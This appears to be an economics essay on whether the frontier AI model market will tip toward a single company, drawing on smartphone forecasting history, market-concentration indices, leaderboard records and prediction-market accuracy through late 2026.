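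Smartphone operating systems are only one case, but a somewhat fairer one, because a forecast about them was singled out before anyone could know how it would turn out. In September 2010 the research firms Gartner and IDC published forecasts for 2014. Elmer-DeWitt (2010), in *The mobile world according to Gartner*, suggested that Fortune readers mark their calendars and check Gartner's numbers four years later.

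Operating systems have indirect network effects through their apps. Symbian, which ran on Nokia's phones, had 46.9 percent of sales in 2009, and Google's Android had 3.9 percent. Gartner (2010) expected Symbian to be only slightly ahead of Android in 2014. IDC also expected Symbian to lead that year, with Android second at 24.6 percent, according to MediaPost's *IDC: Android To Outpace iOS*.

Android overtook Symbian within four months. The Los Angeles Times' *Google’s Android dethrones Nokia’s Symbian as world’s top smart phone operating system* (2011) reported sales of 32.9 million Android phones and 31 million Symbian phones in the last quarter of 2010. Nokia then announced it would move to Microsoft's Windows Phone, and in spring 2011 both research firms published new forecasts. IDC now expected Android to lead in 2015, with Windows Phone second.

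| Operating system | Gartner's 2010 forecast for 2014 (%) | Actual share in 2014 (%) | IDC's 2011 forecast for 2015 (%) | Estimated share in 2015 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 29.6 | 80.7 | 45.4 | 81.2 |
| Symbian | 30.2 | 0.5 or less | 0.2 | under 1 |
| iOS (Apple) | 14.9 | 15.4 | 15.3 | 15.8 |
| BlackBerry | 11.7 | 0.6 | 13.7 | under 1 |
| Windows | 3.9 | 2.8 | 20.9 | 2.2 |

The 2014 shares come from Gartner (2015). The 2015 shares are IDC's estimate from near the end of that year, reported in PhoneArena's *Android handsets expected to have 81.2% of the global market*.

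Gartner's 2010 forecast is less wrong about the leader than it looks, because a gap of 0.6 points between Symbian and Android is close to a prediction that the two had an even chance. For all five systems, the forecast was also closer to the actual shares than the 2009 shares were. Its worst mistake was about concentration. Gartner's analyst said that the market would "consolidate around a few key OS providers", but the firm's numbers imply that the HHI would fall from about 2,900 in 2009 to about 2,200 in 2014, when in fact it rose to almost 6,800.

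New information made one of Gartner's forecasts much worse. In 2010 Gartner predicted that Windows Phone would have 3.9 percent of the market in 2014, which was only about a point too high. In April 2011 it raised its forecast solely because of the alliance with Nokia and, according to Netimperative, predicted 19.5 percent for 2015. Gartner (2016) put the actual share at 1.1 percent in the last quarter of 2015. IDC had made almost the same mistake a few weeks earlier, presumably for the same reason, so the two firms' agreement was very weak evidence for the forecast.

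Both firms did name Android as the future leader in spring 2011. Android was already ahead by then, but most of the market's growth was still to come. IDC counted about 300 million smartphones in 2010, and Gartner counted more than 1.2 billion in 2014. The analysts still underestimated how quickly Android would gain market share. Gartner expected Android to have 49 percent of the market in 2012, but Android already had 52.5 percent in the third quarter of 2011, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google’s Android in 52% of smartphones sold in Q3, report says* (2011).

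At least one observer saw this sooner. On the day Gartner published its 2010 forecast, Weintraub (2010) wrote in *The pros weigh in* that both firms were underestimating Android. Weintraub was right, but many people were commenting on the industry, so at least one of them was bound to be right.

In 2006 IDC expected Windows Mobile to lead the smartphone market in 2010 with a 32.3 percent share, as Keith Andrew recalled on the trade site PocketGamer.biz. This forecast was singled out because it was wrong, so it doesn't show how accurate IDC usually is. But neither the iPhone nor Android had been released in 2006, so nobody could have found the winner by testing the phones then on sale.

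Someone who had correctly picked Android would still have needed to predict which phone maker would benefit most. Samsung, the largest, sold 24.7 percent of smartphones in 2014, down from 30.9 percent in 2013.

### How far ahead each forecast works

Early data were a bad guide to whether these markets would concentrate. Gartner's numbers suggested that the smartphone market would become less concentrated, but it became more so. Gandal and Halaburda saw cryptocurrency moving away from a single winner just before that market also began to concentrate. For the next two to five years, the theory of network effects would have been a better guide than the trend. It would have been less useful for predicting how concentrated the markets would become or whether the concentration would last, as Bitcoin's later loss of share shows.

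An attentive observer can sometimes name the next leader about two to four years ahead, but only if the eventual winner's product is already on sale and either has better reviews than the leader's or is gaining share quickly. In smartphones, the choice was about even in September 2010 and fairly clear by the following spring. Picking the winner was easier in the software evidence than in most real situations, because Tellis and colleagues compared only two or three brands in each market, and a forecaster in a young industry may have to choose among dozens.

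How long a lead will last is the hardest of the three to forecast, and none of these methods helps much. Netscape and Excel both led their markets in the mid-1990s, after overtaking an earlier leader. Netscape lost its lead to Microsoft's Internet Explorer before the end of the decade, while Excel kept its own. It is hard to see how a forecaster could have told from 1995 sales figures which lead would last.

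## Whether frontier AI has the features that make markets tip

Game consoles, cryptocurrencies and phone operating systems become more useful to each buyer as other people choose them, but chatbots mostly don't. Someone who asks ChatGPT to check a contract gets much the same answer whether ten million or a billion other people use it, and two programmers can work on the same code with models from different companies. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) concludes that network effects are much weaker for AI models than for the digital platforms of the 2000s. Some indirect network effects probably exist, but the OECD expects them mainly in the products that companies build on the models.

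In Arthur's model, weak network effects give the more popular product time to win. These effects are weaker in frontier AI than they were for typewriters, so an accidental winner should be less likely. But a market can also concentrate because of data, the cost of training, or the leader's use of its AI to build the next model. The argument that AI will tip must depend mostly on these forces.

### The data feedback loop

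The closest thing to a network effect in AI is the data feedback loop. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, give it a mathematical form. A developer's stock of useful data grows as people use its model and shrinks as the data go out of date:

change in data = η × use − μ × data

Here η is how much useful data each unit of use yields, and μ is the share of the accumulated data that goes out of date each year because people start asking for different things. Zhang and Zhang argue that equal competitors can coexist while η/μ stays below a threshold, but that above it any small advantage grows until one firm has the whole market.

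They illustrate the loop with numbers they chose for a market of four firms. A model that is 1 percent better attracts about 1.9 percent more use and, in time, about 1.9 percent more data. In their model, the extra data pushes the leader further ahead with a force of about 1.6, while competition pulls it back with a force of 0.6, so this market should tip.

Yet Zhang and Zhang describe the same numbers as below the threshold. The threshold itself also has a problem. When a firm's data stock is steady, it equals η/μ times the firm's use. Substituting this into their condition for tipping cancels the ratio, so the speed at which data age makes no difference to whether the market tips. The model shows clearly how a data loop could produce a monopoly, but it provides no evidence that AI is close to one.

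It matters more how much a model improves from user data. Zhang and Zhang expect the loop to strengthen as developers rely more on human feedback and synthetic data. But synthetic data come from computers rather than customers, so they should help whoever has the most computing power. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) forecast nearly the opposite. They argue that progress now depends mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems in a virtual environment that can check its answers. Engineers build these environments, so a developer can have good ones without having many users. This argument seems right for mathematics and much of programming, but less convincing for work that only the customer can judge.

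Korinek and Vipra also doubt that user data are the main source of improvement. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that a data loop can favour the firm that is behind if each new batch of data adds much less than the one before. For example, a newcomer may discover most of its model's common mistakes in its first million conversations, while the leader may discover very few new ones in its hundredth million.

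Newcomers can also get data elsewhere. Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) points to open and commercial sources of training data, and to start-ups that beat technology giants despite having far less user data. Truth on the Market's *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (2026) argues that if the incumbents' data were decisive, open-weight models could not have caught up with closed ones as they have. That is a reasonable test, but its result depends on the benchmark, as the change to Artificial Analysis' index showed.

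The data loop probably helps the leaders a little, but it could tip the market on its own only if it were much stronger than anyone has shown.

### What it costs to stay at the frontier

An industry is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and each customer costs another $50 a year to serve. If one firm serves all 100 million customers, the cost per customer is $50 plus a $30 share of the development cost, or $80. If two firms each spend $3 billion to develop equally good models and serve 50 million customers each, the cost per customer is $50 plus a $60 share, or $110.

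Now suppose the market grows to a billion customers. The cost per customer is $53 with one firm and $56 with two. The industry still fits the definition of a natural monopoly, but a second firm could easily make up the difference with a slightly better or more specialised product.

Goldstein and Salib think AI is in this second situation. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion, the cost of running ChatGPT at around $5 billion, and OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025 at more than $13 billion. A rival that spends another $1 billion on training doesn't waste much in a market of that size.

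These figures leave out much of what a frontier developer spends. The developer does many experimental training runs before the final one, and then has to start on the next model. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading companies make large losses, which they attribute mostly to research, development and growth rather than to failed past investments. But research that a company must repeat every year to stay at the frontier is also a fixed cost, and a much bigger one than a single training run.

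The number of developers that a market can support is then roughly

(total sales × margin) / yearly cost of staying at the frontier,

where the margin is the share of sales left after the cost of serving customers. With sales of $100 billion, a margin of 50 percent and a frontier cost of $10 billion, there is room for five developers. If the frontier cost triples every year and sales only double, two years later there is room for two. If sales triple as well, there is still room for five.

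In 2024, Korinek and Vipra cited an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models had grown about threefold a year, and they couldn't tell whether costs or profits would grow faster. Sales have kept up so far. By July 2026, OpenAI's revenue was running at roughly three times its 2025 level, and Anthropic's had grown much faster. This is only moderately reassuring, because the two companies would also grow rapidly if the market were tipping toward them.

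Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that the high costs were never necessary. He lists cost estimates for OpenAI's models that rise from $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019 to about $500 million for GPT-4.5 in early 2025. GPT-5 used less computing than GPT-4.5 in pre-training, the first and traditionally most expensive stage, and Grogan takes this as proof that the frontier no longer requires massive spending on pre-training. He may be right, but OpenAI got GPT-5's improvement from more work in the later stages of training, where a developer can spend as much as it likes.

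Access to chips, electricity and capital also favours large companies, but it doesn't clearly favour any single developer. According to the OECD, Nvidia had about 90 percent of the market in 2023 for graphics processors, the chips that most developers use to train models. Because Nvidia sells to everyone, its dominance doesn't make any one of its customers dominant. Companies that can pay for chips early or make their own, as Google does, have an advantage. The OECD adds that companies with their own infrastructure can cope better with rising energy costs. It also reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. All five could finance a frontier developer, so capital is a reason to expect a small group at the front rather than one company.

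A rich latecomer has already caught up once. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later its Grok-2 model was in the top three of a popular ranking. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can enter. Nor has being early and rich guaranteed success. In 2017 Google had the money and the data centres, and its researchers had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but Goldstein and Salib point out that OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it. However, all of these companies entered when a frontier model cost far less than it does now.

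Staff who change jobs take what they know with them, which helps new companies start. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example. But Korinek and Vipra note that researchers like to work where there is plenty of computing power and other good researchers, so an entrant has to pay extra to attract them. Mobility also helps rich companies absorb new ones. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal.

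### How closely followers can follow

A company that is willing to be second can spend much less. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $59 million in six months and $12.5 million in two years. The six-month saving is useful, but a frontier model would still be expensive.

Their more important argument is that each further gain in ability takes many times more computing than the last, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing can build a model that is only somewhat worse. Their main example is DeepSeek's V3, which came out 21 months after GPT-4 and was much better. It cost just over $5 million to train, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4. Critics object that the $5 million excludes the research that made such a cheap model possible. Goldstein and Salib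 reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out similar costs, and that anyone can now use what DeepSeek published.

Followers can also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The leader's spending on its own model then helps its rival too. But followers can only distill models they can use, and developers have begun to withhold some. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) discusses Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict access to a new class of model, Claude Mythos Preview, while selling a less capable one to everybody. If leaders do this for long periods, followers will be copying models that are already out of date.

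Goldstein and Salib estimate that open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and Qwen are about six months behind the frontier, but the article they cite is from November 2024, so the number is rough. Grogan claimed in March 2026 that open-weight models had reached the frontier and that closed-model companies had lost their advantage, but later evidence is against him. In October, the best open-weight model was 12 points behind on Artificial Analysis' newer index, and customers were paying Anthropic and OpenAI more than ever.

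Prices show how much protection a lead of this length provides. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. Goldstein and Salib stress that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (pieces of words) for o3 and only $1.25 for GPT-5, a better model, in August 2025. But the price of the best models then rose. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) lists June 2026 input prices of $1.25 for GPT-5.1, $1.75 for GPT-5.2, $2.50 for GPT-5.4 and $5 for GPT-5.5. Per million output tokens, GPT-5.5 cost $30 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 cost $25, while GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, cost about $4.

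Followers seem to force down the price of whatever they can match, but leaders can still charge six times as much for what followers can't match. This gives leaders an advantage, though they have to keep renewing it.

### Whether customers switch

*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) argues that companies rarely replace an AI model provider and instead add another. This practice, called multihoming, lets a newcomer win some of a customer's work without having to win all of it. The paper uses it to explain a survey in which only 11 percent of teams had changed their model provider in the past year, while 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. A low switching rate can therefore make business customers look more locked in than they are.

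The most direct evidence on switching comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software can use many developers' models and switch between them with little technical effort. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models processed about 80 percent of all tokens there between May and September 2025. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, against $0.23 for open models that reached roughly 90 percent of their performance. It also reports that by July 2026 the closed models of the four leading American developers had only 23 percent of the traffic, although their use had grown.

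This is a large shift for a single year, but in tokens rather than spending. If all the other tokens had gone to open models, and prices had stayed at their 2025 averages, 23 percent of the tokens would still have brought in about 70 percent of the spending. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they chose a service designed for switching between models.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the same marketplace, found that models priced 10 percent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. Customers may still care about price, because the study compares different models and the cheap ones tend to be worse. It can't show what would happen if one developer cut its price and nothing else changed. Its more useful finding is that customers use closed models for valuable tasks and open ones for large volumes of less valuable work. A leading developer could therefore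 lose most of the traffic but keep the customers who care most about quality.

Easy switching is usually an argument against tipping, since customers can leave as soon as a rival is better, but it can also help a market tip. In Zhang and Zhang's model, the data loop gets stronger when customers respond more to quality, because a small improvement then brings in more users and more data. If one developer pulled well ahead, easy switching would help it take over the market sooner.

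*Up the Stack* describes how AI companies are trying to create switching costs like those of business software, an industry with gross margins of 75 percent or more. A chatbot's record of past conversations, for example, is hard to move to a competitor. Besanson expects software that routes requests between models to make switching easier over time, except where a company has built its product around one model's features. Even if the developers succeed, several companies will probably each keep their own customers, rather than one company having them all.

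### How economists have judged the market

Economists' assessments have changed with the market. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) wrote that the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly. At the time, GPT-4 was far ahead of every other model. A year later, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4, and Vipra and Korinek described competition as fierce. They still worried about tipping, noting that many digital platforms also went through years of competition and heavy losses before most competitors gave up and one or a few survivors could raise prices.

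In *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk adapted general criteria for a natural monopoly to the way companies produce AI models, then applied them to the market at the time. The method is sensible, but its conclusions can quickly become outdated. Goldstein and Salib object that the RAND study and both of Korinek and Vipra's came before the shift to reinforcement learning and before DeepSeek showed how cheaply a follower could train a model.

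The OECD's brief is more recent and partly supports both views. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of language model developers grew from 9 to 47, and the number on the economic frontier of quality and price has risen from 2 to 8 in about three years. The OECD still expects the risks to competition to intensify, mainly because a few companies control the chips, cloud services and capital.

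These authors largely agree about the present but disagree about whether the cost of staying at the frontier will grow faster than the market. The OECD's caution on this seems more justified than Goldstein and Salib's confidence. Forty-seven developers are a good sign for customers who want cheap AI, but most of them aren't trying to build the most capable model. The cost evidence suggests that only a small group will compete at the frontier, and one company would dominate only if something made its lead grow.

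### AI that speeds up AI research

Korinek and Vipra describe what they call an intelligence feedback loop. A developer with better AI than its rivals can use it internally to build its next model faster, which gives it still better AI to work with. They argue that this could keep widening the leader's advantage, provided that progress doesn't get harder too quickly.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough measurement yet of the first half of this loop. METR, which evaluates AI systems independently of the companies that build them, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's combined capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half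 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the number ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. If both central figures are right, Anthropic without AI's help would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year.

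OpenAI has measured how much research work its coding agents can finish without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for customers. OpenAI had warned in a September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), that research has many bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep pace with figures like these.

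All this is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research. It doesn't follow that the leader pulls away, because followers use AI too. Suppose we measure capability in months of progress at the old pace, and the leader starts six months ahead. The result after one year depends on who speeds up and when:

| Who doubles their pace | Gap in capability after a year | Time the follower needs to close it |
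|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | 6 months |
| Both, at the same time | 6 | 3 months |
| Each, on reaching the leader's starting level | 12 | 6 months |
| Only the leader | 18 | 18 months |

The last column is how long the follower would take to reach the leader's position at the end of the year. If both companies speed up together, the lead shrinks from six months to three, since the follower can cover the same distance in half the time. If each company speeds up when its own AI becomes good enough, the follower repeats the leader's path six months later, so the lead stays at six months even though the gap in capability doubles. The lead grows in both months and capability only if the leader gains more from AI than the follower will gain even after reaching the same level.

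Frontier AI might have the features that make markets tip. A leader can use its best model internally before anyone else has access to it, and can withhold it for as long as it likes. Running agents is also expensive. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a day for OpenAI's heaviest users, and a follower with little money or few chips couldn't let its researchers use agents that heavily. If AI does most of the research, a developer with more computing power can run more AI researchers as well as more training.

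On the other hand, a method that speeds up one developer's progress can spread within months to rivals with far less money. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that AI progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI introduced the first well-known one, o1, in late 2024. By January 2025 DeepSeek, a much poorer company, had released R1, which by Grogan's account was as good or better.

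METR studied only Anthropic, so its estimate can't show whether Anthropic gains more than its competitors. Since OpenAI also reports rapid gains, the two middle rows of the table seem to best describe the richest developers. The last row is more plausible for a follower with far fewer chips. If it came to describe the top two as well, whichever company was ahead at that point would probably stay ahead. Their best models were so close in October 2026 that a forecaster would be hardly more able than Arthur's observer to predict which company that will be.

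## Who has led since 2023, and how well forecasters saw it coming

In 2023 OpenAI was ahead in capability, sales and users. By November 2026 three companies could each claim to lead. Google had the top model on the best-known public leaderboard, Anthropic sold the most to businesses, and OpenAI had the most users.

### Who had the best model

The longest record of who has the best model comes from Arena, a website formerly called LMSYS Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores like those of chess players. If model A scores Δ points more than model B, the chance that a visitor prefers A's answer is

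1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

A lead of 100 points gives A a 64 percent chance.

The table takes 2023 and 2024 from Korinek and Vipra, and early 2025 from Polyguana's *Will Anthropic have the top AI model on February 28?*. From August 2025, it uses DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026), which lists the leader at the end of each month using data from betting exchanges that pay out based on the Arena ranking.

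| Date | Developer with the top model |
|---|---|
| March 2023 to early 2024 | OpenAI |
| March 2024 | Anthropic, briefly |
| Around the start of August 2024 | Google, for about a week |
| September 2024 | OpenAI |
| End of February 2025 | xAI |
| August 2025 to January 2026 | Google |
| February to September 2026 | Anthropic |
| October and November 2026 | Google |

OpenAI also regained first place between Anthropic's lead in March 2024 and Google's that summer. The lead therefore changed hands at least eight times among four companies, and probably more often, because the later records show only who was first at the end of a month.

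Most of these leads were small. In September 2024, Korinek and Vipra calculated that OpenAI's top model had a 52 percent chance of beating Google's, which ranked second, and a 57 percent chance of beating Meta's, which ranked fifth. The gaps were no wider two years later. 金融界's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon entered in first place in the week of 9 November. A week later it had 1,527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1,503, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Under the rating formula, a visitor would prefer the first-placed model to the seventh only 53 percent of the time. Fable 5.2 ranked first that month on Artificial Analysis' index, which uses set tasks instead of votes.

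GPT-4's lead in 2023 was much larger. Korinek and Vipra's account of a market with one clear leader seems to have been accurate that September, but as a forecast it would have been wrong within about six months, when Anthropic took first place. By September 2024 the original GPT-4 was 130 points behind OpenAI's latest model, and a visitor would have preferred the newer model about 68 percent of the time.

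### Who had the customers

The lead in sales has changed less often. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that OpenAI took 39 percent of spending on generative AI in 2023. Microsoft took another 30 percent with products that ran on OpenAI's models, and Google took 7 percent.

By 2025 Anthropic was ahead among business customers. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates how companies divide their spending on API access, which lets their own software use a developer's models:

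| Developer | 2025 (%) | 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | 55 |
| OpenAI | 27 | 31 |
| Google | 21 | 9 |
| All others | 12 | 5 |

Menlo is a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, so it has a reason to prefer figures like these. The companies' revenue is a rough check on them. Anthropic took in about 1.7 times as much as OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, and Menlo's shares imply a ratio of 1.8. Revenue includes consumer subscriptions, so the two ratios don't measure the same thing, but they make it unlikely that Menlo has the order wrong.

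Google's share of this spending fell by more than half, to 9 percent, although Google had the top model on Arena for much of the period. Its sales probably still grew. Menlo estimates that total business spending on AI rose more than fivefold, so Google's smaller share would be worth more than twice what it had before.

Ramp, which handles corporate cards and bill payments, counts how many of its American business customers pay each developer. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8 percent paid Anthropic, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI and 6.3 percent paid SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. Anthropic's lead is much narrower here than in Menlo's figures, partly because Ramp counts a small firm with one subscription the same as a firm that spends millions, while 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of what Ramp's customers spend on OpenAI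 and Anthropic.

Ramp's figures also show that multihoming is common. While 56.8 percent of the businesses paid for any AI, the shares that paid Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4 percent. At least 28.6 percent must therefore have paid both, which is about half of the businesses that paid for AI.

Other counts from the same autumn point to other leaders. In an August survey, 33 percent of the companies that named a main platform for running AI agents chose OpenAI's, 24 percent chose Google's and 11 percent chose Anthropic's (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). The survey is a weak guide to trends because its leader changed repeatedly between April and August as different people answered it. In the week of 7 September 2026, customers on the OpenRouter marketplace spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time since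 February 2024.

The OpenRouter figures are the best evidence here that a careful observer could have seen Anthropic's rise coming. OpenRouter's customers, who could switch with little effort, were already spending more on Anthropic than on OpenAI in 2024, while Korinek and Vipra still gave OpenAI a significant lead in both users and revenue. But OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market, and the right early sign is much easier to pick out in hindsight. If the same sign still works, OpenAI may be about to catch up. Ramp's data weakly support this, since spending on OpenAI grew by 2.1 percent in October and spending on Anthropic by 0.5 percent.

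OpenAI has had the most users throughout this period. PredictMarketCap's *The AI Race According to Prediction Markets* (March 2026) still described it as the leader in users but gave it little chance of having the best model at the end of the year.

### How concentrated the market is

Menlo's shares make it possible to calculate the HHI for both years:

2025: 40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770

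2026: 55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067

Both figures leave out the smaller developers, but including them would add at most 144 points in 2025 and 25 in 2026. In 2025 the market was already well above the US threshold of 1,800 for high concentration, and it has become more concentrated since. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which fell from 3.6 in 2025 to 2.5 in 2026.

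The spending estimates for 2023 give an even higher HHI. Microsoft depended on OpenAI's models, and if its share counts as OpenAI's, the HHI was at least 69² + 7² = 4,810. If the two companies count separately, it was at least 2,470. The comparison is loose because the 2023 estimates cover a broader market than Menlo's.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the same index and concludes that AI models are the least concentrated part of the industry, far less so than chips or refined minerals. The difference comes from what goes into the index:

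| What the shares measure | HHI |
|---|---|
| Business spending on APIs, 2026 | about 4,100 |
| Use on OpenRouter, 20 July 2026 | 1,149 |
| Models released in 2025, by developer | about 490 |
| Models released in 2026 up to July, by country | 5,539 |

The index of 490 counts every release equally, so a model with hardly any customers counts as much as one that earns billions. It also covers 164 models from a single year, far more than the handful anyone would call the best. The OpenRouter figure measures the amount of text processed, which gives cheap models a lot of weight. Spending is a better guide to market power because it weights each model by what customers pay for it.

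The index by country counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as a single American competitor. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68. If two countries each released half the models, the HHI would be 5,000, so the 2026 score of 5,539 doesn't mean that one country dominates. That score is also based on only 23 models.

Anyone who predicted in 2023 that a few developers would take most of the money has been right so far. A prediction that OpenAI would lead them has held for number of users but not for spending by businesses.

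### What traders expected

Better-defined forecasts come from Polymarket and Kalshi, exchanges where people bet on future events, including which developer will have the best AI model on a given day. A contract pays $1 if the developer it names has the best model that day and nothing otherwise, so a price of 74 cents implies a chance of about 74 percent.

In December 2025, Polymarket's traders gave Google a 74 percent chance of having the best model at the end of March 2026 and 65 percent at the end of June, according to Kubinec's *Prediction markets*. In January, Google's chance for March rose to 79 percent, with Anthropic at 3.6 percent, according to a stored copy of the contract's page, *Which company has the best AI model end of March?*

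Anthropic then took first place in February and kept it for eight months. By 24 March, PredictMarketCap gave Anthropic a 97 percent chance of being first at the end of that month, which it was.

A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. For the December forecast that Google would lead at the end of March, the score is

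(0.74 − 0)² = 0.55.

A forecaster who gave Google a 50 percent chance would have scored 0.25, and one who considered it one of four equal contenders would have scored 0.06.

Here are the scores for that forecast and five others, each based on the price of the favourite:

| Date of forecast | For the end of | Favourite | Actual leader | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | December 2025 | Google, 36% | Google | 0.41 |
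| December 2025 | March 2026 | Google, 74% | Anthropic | 0.55 |
| December 2025 | June 2026 | Google, 65% | Anthropic | 0.42 |
| 24 March 2026 | March 2026 | Anthropic, 97% | Anthropic | 0.001 |
| 24 March 2026 | June 2026 | Anthropic, 57% | Anthropic | 0.18 |
| 13 October 2026 | October 2026 | Google, 70% | Google | 0.09 |

*What organization will top the LLM leaderboards on LMArena* (2025) gives the January 2025 price, with OpenAI close behind at 33 percent. Polyguana's *Will Tencent have the top AI model on December 31?* records the result. The October price comes from 吳 (2026), *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*.

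The forecasts made within three weeks of the deadline were good, and those made three months or more ahead were mostly poor. The January 2025 forecast deserves some credit, because its favourite won and an equal split among four companies would have scored 0.56. Six forecasts are too few to say how accurate these traders usually are, especially as journalists chose which prices to report and the two forecasts from December 2025 failed for the same reason.

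That reason was Claude Opus 4.6, which nobody outside Anthropic could have compared with its rivals in December. Kalshi, whose contracts name individual models, paid out on it for February, and Menlo dates the model's launch to around the start of that month. Forecasters had the same problem with smartphones in 2006, before the iPhone and Android came out, but in AI a decisive new product can arrive within weeks.

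The monthly record also makes it possible to test the simplest forecast, that whoever is first now will still be first later. From August 2025 to October 2026 it would have been right:

- one month ahead, 12 times out of 14
- three months ahead, 8 times out of 12
- six months ahead, 2 times out of 9

These counts are rough because they come from only two changes of leader. Still, the steep drop suggests that the current ranking helps a good deal in predicting who will lead next month, but very little in predicting who will lead in six months.

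Traders also seem to have relied on the current ranking. In February, Octagon AI listed Google's Gemini as the favourite for the end of 2026, at 48 percent. By 24 March Anthropic was the favourite, also at 48 percent, and in spring Solflare's *Best AI at the end of 2026?* put it at 51 percent. A June copy of Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* shows Anthropic at 67 percent and Google at 15. Google then regained first place in October and still held it in late November. Anthropic could still win, because the contract settles on 31 December, but Gemini 4 Carbon was leading Kalshi's December market.

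Traders did sometimes look beyond the current leader. Kubinec notes that Kalshi's traders grew more confident in Google during 2025, well before Google released Gemini 3. On 13 October 2026, after Anthropic had won eight month-ends in a row, Polymarket's traders made Google the favourite, a switch the simple rule would have missed.

### What "best model" means in these contracts

Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of March?* reproduces the rules of the contract that Anthropic won. The winner is the company whose model has the highest score on Arena's text leaderboard at noon, New York time, on the last day of the month. The contract uses the scores without Arena's correction for the length and formatting of answers. Ties go to the company that comes first alphabetically.

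A company can therefore win by one point for one hour. It can also lose with the best model in the world if it hasn't released that model, or if the model is better at long programming jobs than at pleasing visitors to Arena's website. Asterisk (2026) analyzed thousands of contracts and calls those on AI models too poor to help anyone choose a supplier or write a regulation. It adds that AI experts don't consider Arena a credible measure. This is a little harsh, since the winners on Arena have all been serious developers, but the ranking measures popularity much better than ability.

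Kalshi's contracts are narrower still, because they name individual models. In July, September and October 2026, none of the listed models finished first, so every bet on a named model lost. Someone who correctly expected Google to win in October could have lost money by picking the wrong Gemini model.

Prices are also imperfect measures of probability. PredictMarketCap's four main prices for the end of June add up to 116 percent, although only one company could win. Scaling them to total 100 percent would lower Anthropic's chance from 57 percent to about 49. A nearly certain outcome also rarely trades at its full value, because few people will tie up $99.90 for a week to earn ten cents.

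Long-range prices also reflect very little trading. When Polymarket's traders put Anthropic at 67 percent for the end of 2026, they had traded only $11,618 on the whole question, compared with more than $22 million on the contract for June. Asterisk found that among markets lasting at least 90 days, those with more trading tended to be more accurate, so prices based on the least trading are probably the least reliable.

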